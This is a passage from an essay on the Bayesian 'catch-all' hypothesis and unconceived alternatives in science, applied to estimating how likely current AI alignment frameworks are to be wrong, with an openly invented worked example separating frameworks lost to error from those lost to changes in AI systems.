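Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, use the example of a food inspector to explain what the catch-all is for. The inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. The probability of that is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and one in 3,125 if it is careless. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, she should now think a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one.

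Then it occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives this idea the same starting probability as the others, it is now 3,125 times (1/0.00032) as probable as a careless kitchen.

Standard Bayesian rules don't allow a new hypothesis to be added, because a hypothesis that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore put a catch-all on the list and split each new hypothesis off from it, keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses the same. Suppose a researcher who is considering only theories A, B and C gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Someone proposes D, and the researcher gives it 0.2. The other three probabilities then fall by a fifth, to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so A is still four times as probable as C.

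These numbers leave out the catch-all, whose probability Wenmackers and Romeijn don't specify. This avoids a problem that the philosopher John Earman raised. If each new theory takes its probability from a fixed amount set aside for the catch-all, later theories start with less and less, and eventually a good one may have no real chance. But Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the resulting probabilities hold only on the assumption that the true theory is already on the list.

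### Can a track record supply the number?

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), the philosopher Wesley Salmon made much the same complaint as Barnard. A Bayesian needs each hypothesis's *likelihood*, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. Working this out for the catch-all would mean trying to "guess the future history of science".

Salmon's solution was to compare two theories at a time:

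P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The catch-all drops out of this equation. The result shows which theory the evidence E favours, but both could still be wrong. Salmon gives an example. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster described dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases, which neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at that point, but comparing the two theories would not have revealed this.

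Salmon's complaint was about likelihoods, and he was much less worried about the catch-all's prior probability, its probability before the evidence in question comes in. He thought priors could be rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a given kind succeed. He also cited with approval Shimony's view that science has proved difficult enough to justify a fairly high prior for the catch-all.

Later critics went further, saying there is no principled way to give the catch-all any probability because nobody knows its content. De Canson (2024) replies in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that people can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to state it explicitly. Suppose you receive a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, you have good reason to expect something else, though you couldn't say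 what. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many fashionable theories the field has abandoned may reasonably expect the current ones to be abandoned too.

De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesians need a catch-all because their probabilities must cover every possibility, including those the known theories leave out. Separating a new theory from the catch-all is no stranger than dividing poetry into prose and verse after learning about prose poems.

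So a track record can be evidence about the size of the catch-all probability. But the book example works because the friend's taste is fairly constant. If the friend had recently switched from experimental fiction to cookery books, their earlier presents would be a poor guide to this one.

### Drawing from the wrong urn

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that both sides of the debate about scientific realism misread the track record. They compare the mistake to a common one in medicine. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will pick out the one who is ill and about 50 who aren't, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. People who think a positive result makes illness almost certain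 are ignoring the *base rate*, which is how common the disease is.

Realists treat a theory's success as a positive test for truth, but even a good test proves little if true theories are rare among the candidates. The pessimists' argument also depends on how common true theories are. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen whose terms don't. Even if he was right, six in seven of today's successful theories need not be false, because true theories may have been rarer in the past. Magnus and Callender compare this to pouring half the balls from one urn into a second and drawing only from the second. The draws show what is in the first urn only if both urns have the same mixture.

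Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could find the base rate for science as a whole, and prefer "retail" arguments about particular things, such as atoms, to "wholesale" arguments about all of science. They accept that the two differ only in degree. An estimate for AI alignment falls between them, since it covers one small field but groups theories as different as the coherence argument and the persona account.

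A change of systems is good reason to suspect that the mixture has changed. Højmark's team could test ideas about reward-seeking on the models those ideas described, whereas in 2016 MIRI was reasoning about machines that nobody had built. Current frameworks may therefore contain fewer errors. But today's models are also far more complicated than an Atari player, which could make errors more common. The past error rate is a reasonable starting point, which researchers should adjust for the evidence behind each framework.

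### Separating today's systems from tomorrow's

The catch-all hypothesis is vague until someone says which systems the theories are supposed to describe. All current theories might be wrong about the language-model agents people use today, or one might be right about those agents but none right about whatever replaces them. These possibilities have different probabilities, and the two kinds of turnover affect those probabilities differently.

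The calculation needs four numbers:

- *e* is the chance that a framework is wrong about the systems it was built for. This includes errors that only a change brought to light, as with the Phillips-curve menu.
- *c* is the chance that a framework which is right about its own systems fails at the next change.
- *u_e* is the share of frameworks lost to error whose successor nobody had conceived while the old framework was in use.
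- *u_c* is the same share for frameworks lost to change.

The u's are needed because the catch-all hypothesis is true only if every known theory is false. If the leading framework is wrong but a known rival is right, the catch-all is false. So for today's systems,

catch-all today = e × u_e

and for the systems that follow one change,

catch-all after a change = e × u_e + (1 − e) × c × u_c.

These formulas assume that today's framework is as likely to be wrong as past ones were, that what happens to each framework is independent of what happens to the others, and that the next change will be about as destructive as earlier ones. They also assume that whether anyone has conceived of a successor depends only on how the old framework fell. The last assumption is that the change doesn't affect cases where today's framework is wrong, so if nobody had the right theory before the change, nobody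 has it afterwards, and a known rival that was right remains right.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a field has had ten frameworks, each of which went through one change of systems. Two turned out to be wrong about their own systems, five were replaced because the systems changed, and three are still in use. Suppose also that u_e = 0.8 and u_c = 0.5. All these figures are invented.

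Simple fractions are unreliable with so few cases, so the example uses Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the count. Two of the ten frameworks fell by error, so e = (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.25. Of the eight that were right as far as anyone knows, five fell at the change, so c = (5 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. The catch-all is then

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 today, and

0.20 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.425 after a change.

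Someone who didn't separate the two causes would count seven losses out of ten, for which Laplace's rule gives 8/12, or 0.67. On average, about 59 per cent of the seven had a successor that nobody had conceived. Multiplying 0.67 by 0.59 gives a catch-all probability of 0.39, which they would use for both today's systems and later ones.

| How the losses are counted | Catch-all today | Catch-all after a change |
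|---|---|---|
| Two by error, five by change | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| All seven together | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Four by error, three by change | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Pooling the two kinds of loss nearly doubles the catch-all probability for today's systems but barely changes the probability after a change. The small difference after a change comes from Laplace's rule, since plain fractions give 0.41 whether or not the losses are pooled. Each past framework had already gone through a change, so the overall loss rate is reasonable for estimating the effect of another change, but not for judging how well current theories describe current systems.

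The last row supposes that a historian finds that two of the frameworks counted as lost to change had been wrong all along. Today's catch-all probability then rises by two-thirds, from 0.20 to 0.33, while the later one rises by only about an eighth. The tests for telling error from change therefore matter most to people who want to know how far to trust theories of current systems.

A change might not happen at all before the date a researcher cares about. If it has a probability q, the formula becomes

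e × u_e + q × (1 − e) × c × u_c.

With q = 0.2 the invented field's catch-all is 0.245, and with q = 0.8 it is 0.38. In optics q is practically zero, since light doesn't change, so only error contributes to the catch-all. In AI, engineers have changed the main kind of system twice in about ten years, so q is large for any forecast that looks several years ahead. A long forecast may have to allow for two changes. The chance that a sound framework fails at one or more of them is then 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, which raises the catch-all to about 0.515. That is probably still too low, because people are less likely to have thought of a theory that fits the systems two changes ahead than one that fits the systems after the next change.

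The calculation also assumes that if the leading framework is wrong about current systems and a known rival is right, the rival will still hold after the next change. This is plainly too favorable to today's theories, because the rival might fail at that change too. Allowing for that raises the figure after one change from 0.425 to 0.44.

### Frameworks that nobody finished testing

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* suggests that finding a superior new theory may be a reason to raise the catch-all's probability, because it is one more case of people missing something. That makes sense when the old theory was wrong. If an eleventh framework in the invented field turned out to be wrong about its own systems, today's catch-all would rise from 0.20 to about 0.25.

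But if the eleventh framework fell because the systems changed, today's catch-all probability would drop to about 0.18, because the calculation counts every framework lost to change as one that was right about its own systems. Researchers may just have stopped testing it. A medical researcher studying a disease that takes years to appear would not count patients who moved abroad after six months as healthy.

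One remedy is to count only the frameworks known to have been wrong or to have survived. In the example, two were wrong and three survived, so Laplace's rule gives e = (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 3/7. Today's catch-all probability then rises from 0.20 to about 0.34. The probability after a change also rises, to about 0.48, once c allows for the likelihood that some of the five displaced frameworks were wrong too.

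This remedy probably overcorrects, because it treats the displaced frameworks as if nobody had tested them. If each had been through about half the testing it needed, counting it as half a case would give a catch-all probability of about 0.25 today. But when a new kind of system appears, researchers may be quickest to drop frameworks that are already in trouble. The displaced frameworks would then contain more errors than the others, and even 0.34 might be too low. The surviving frameworks may also contain undiscovered errors.

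Changes in AI systems also cut short the kind of search that could show a theory has no good rivals. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, failing to find an alternative to a theory is evidence for it, because if there were many alternatives, somebody would probably have found one. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass, for decades before they could test it directly. The proof requires only that we allow some chance that the number of alternatives is finite.

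The proof doesn't establish how strong this evidence is. Dawid and his co-authors point out that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and may support that explanation more. A short search is weaker evidence still. Chat assistants were the main subject of alignment research for only about two years before attention moved to agents, so it means little that nobody had found a better theory of them by then.

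*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that people may eventually have good evidence that no plausible alternatives remain, for example if theories stay stable for a very long time while scientists try hard to replace them. Present-day scientists would be like the masons who began a cathedral knowing that they wouldn't live to see it finished. In AI, people could get such evidence only if engineers kept building similar systems for long enough. If engineers keep changing the systems, theories may never stay in use for long, even if each is true of the systems it describes.

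### How much ten cases can show

Ten cases are too few to estimate e precisely. Laplace's rule treats every value of e as equally likely at the start, so after two errors in ten there is a 90 per cent chance that e lies between about 0.08 and 0.47. Even if u_e is exactly 0.8, the corresponding range for today's catch-all is 0.06 to 0.38. The difference between 0.20 and 0.34 is well within the uncertainty of the original estimate, though the correction still shifts the whole range upwards.

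The real range is wider, because nobody knows u_e exactly and frameworks in one field are seldom independent. The coherence argument and the cauldron argument both rested on the assumption that advanced AI would act like a maximizer. If that assumption was mistaken, counting the two frameworks as separate cases would overstate the evidence, because they share one mistake. The actual alignment cases may also leave out frameworks that kept working without drawing attention.

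A single figure such as 0.20 is best used to check which assumptions matter. A researcher could reasonably report a range instead, or give no number and say only that the catch-all probability is larger for the next kind of system than for the present one. That comparison holds for any choice of the four numbers, as long as a change in the systems might make a sound framework fail and leave nobody with a replacement.

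### Old ideas and unforeseen systems

The share u_c depends on where replacement theories come from. When engineers applied heavy reinforcement learning to language models, alignment researchers could go back to theories they had developed for RL agents. If one of those theories is right about the new agents, that doesn't support the catch-all, because somebody had already thought of the theory. In the invented field, if u_c is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the catch-all probability after the systems change is 0.335 instead of 0.425.

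A framework that was dropped because AI systems changed should therefore stay on the list of hypotheses about future systems, since nobody has shown that it was wrong and it may apply again. That reason doesn't cover a framework that was dropped because it was wrong. When an old idea is only partly revived, it is harder to decide whether to count it as new. For example, the worry that trained agents seek reward returned with a new explanation of why they would, so people had already thought of the conclusion but not of the theory that now supports it. Someone who cares only about predicting behaviour might count this as an old idea, but the new explanation matters to someone who wants to know when the prediction will fail.

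Some changes bring systems that nobody had described in advance. GPT-3, for instance, fit none of the four kinds of AI system that janus listed. People are unlikely to have a theory ready for a kind of system they haven't imagined, so both c and u_c should be higher for these changes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the next change has a 20 per cent chance of bringing an unforeseen kind of system, for which c and u_c are both 0.9. If the original values apply to the other 80 per cent, the catch-all after a change rises from 0.425 to about 0.50. The history of AI has only two such changes to draw on, which is too few to estimate how often a change brings an unforeseen kind of system.

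A new kind of system can also cast doubt on theories of the old kind. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* tells a story about archaeologists who find an ancient civilization's temples covered in pictures of ducks. A few years later, somebody discovers the remains of an extinct animal, the rabbit, and a young archaeologist realizes that the pictures might show rabbits instead. The pictures are the same as before, but nobody could have suggested this alternative until the discovery. GPT-4 had a similar effect on the cauldron argument, because it showed that a machine could act sensibly on a vague instruction without a formula to maximize.

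A change in AI systems can also affect the error part of the catch-all probability. When a new kind of system appears, researchers should revisit their theories of older systems and check whether the new one suggests another explanation of the same behaviour. If it does, some frameworks that seemed to have been replaced because the systems changed may have to be counted as errors.

### If only future systems matter

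Alignment researchers might object that they study current models mainly to learn how to make much more powerful ones safe, so they should fully count losses caused by changes in AI systems.

For that purpose they should use the figure after a change, with q set to the chance of a change before the powerful systems arrive. In the invented field, this figure is 0.425 if one change is certain, and pooling all seven losses gives nearly the same answer. The objection is therefore right that the reason past frameworks were replaced can make little practical difference in a forecast of this kind.

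But researchers still need to separate the causes if systems will change more or less often in the future than they did in the past. The pooled figure of 0.39 is based on one system change per framework, and they can't adjust it for a period with none or three. Alignment researchers also face questions about present systems, and the pooled figure is wrong for those. A company deciding whether to release a model it has already trained needs to know whether its theories are right about that model, and a long history of theories going out of date is only weak evidence that they are wrong.

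The two parts of the catch-all also require different work. Researchers can reduce the part due to error by testing frameworks on current systems and looking for rivals that fit the existing evidence, but this doesn't help when the next change in systems makes a sound theory irrelevant. To reduce the part due to change, researchers need to specify which features of a system each theory depends on, so that people can check early whether a new system has them. Developers could help by giving outside researchers time to study a new kind of system before building on it, because a theory's failure does much less harm if someone discovers it before the system is widely used.
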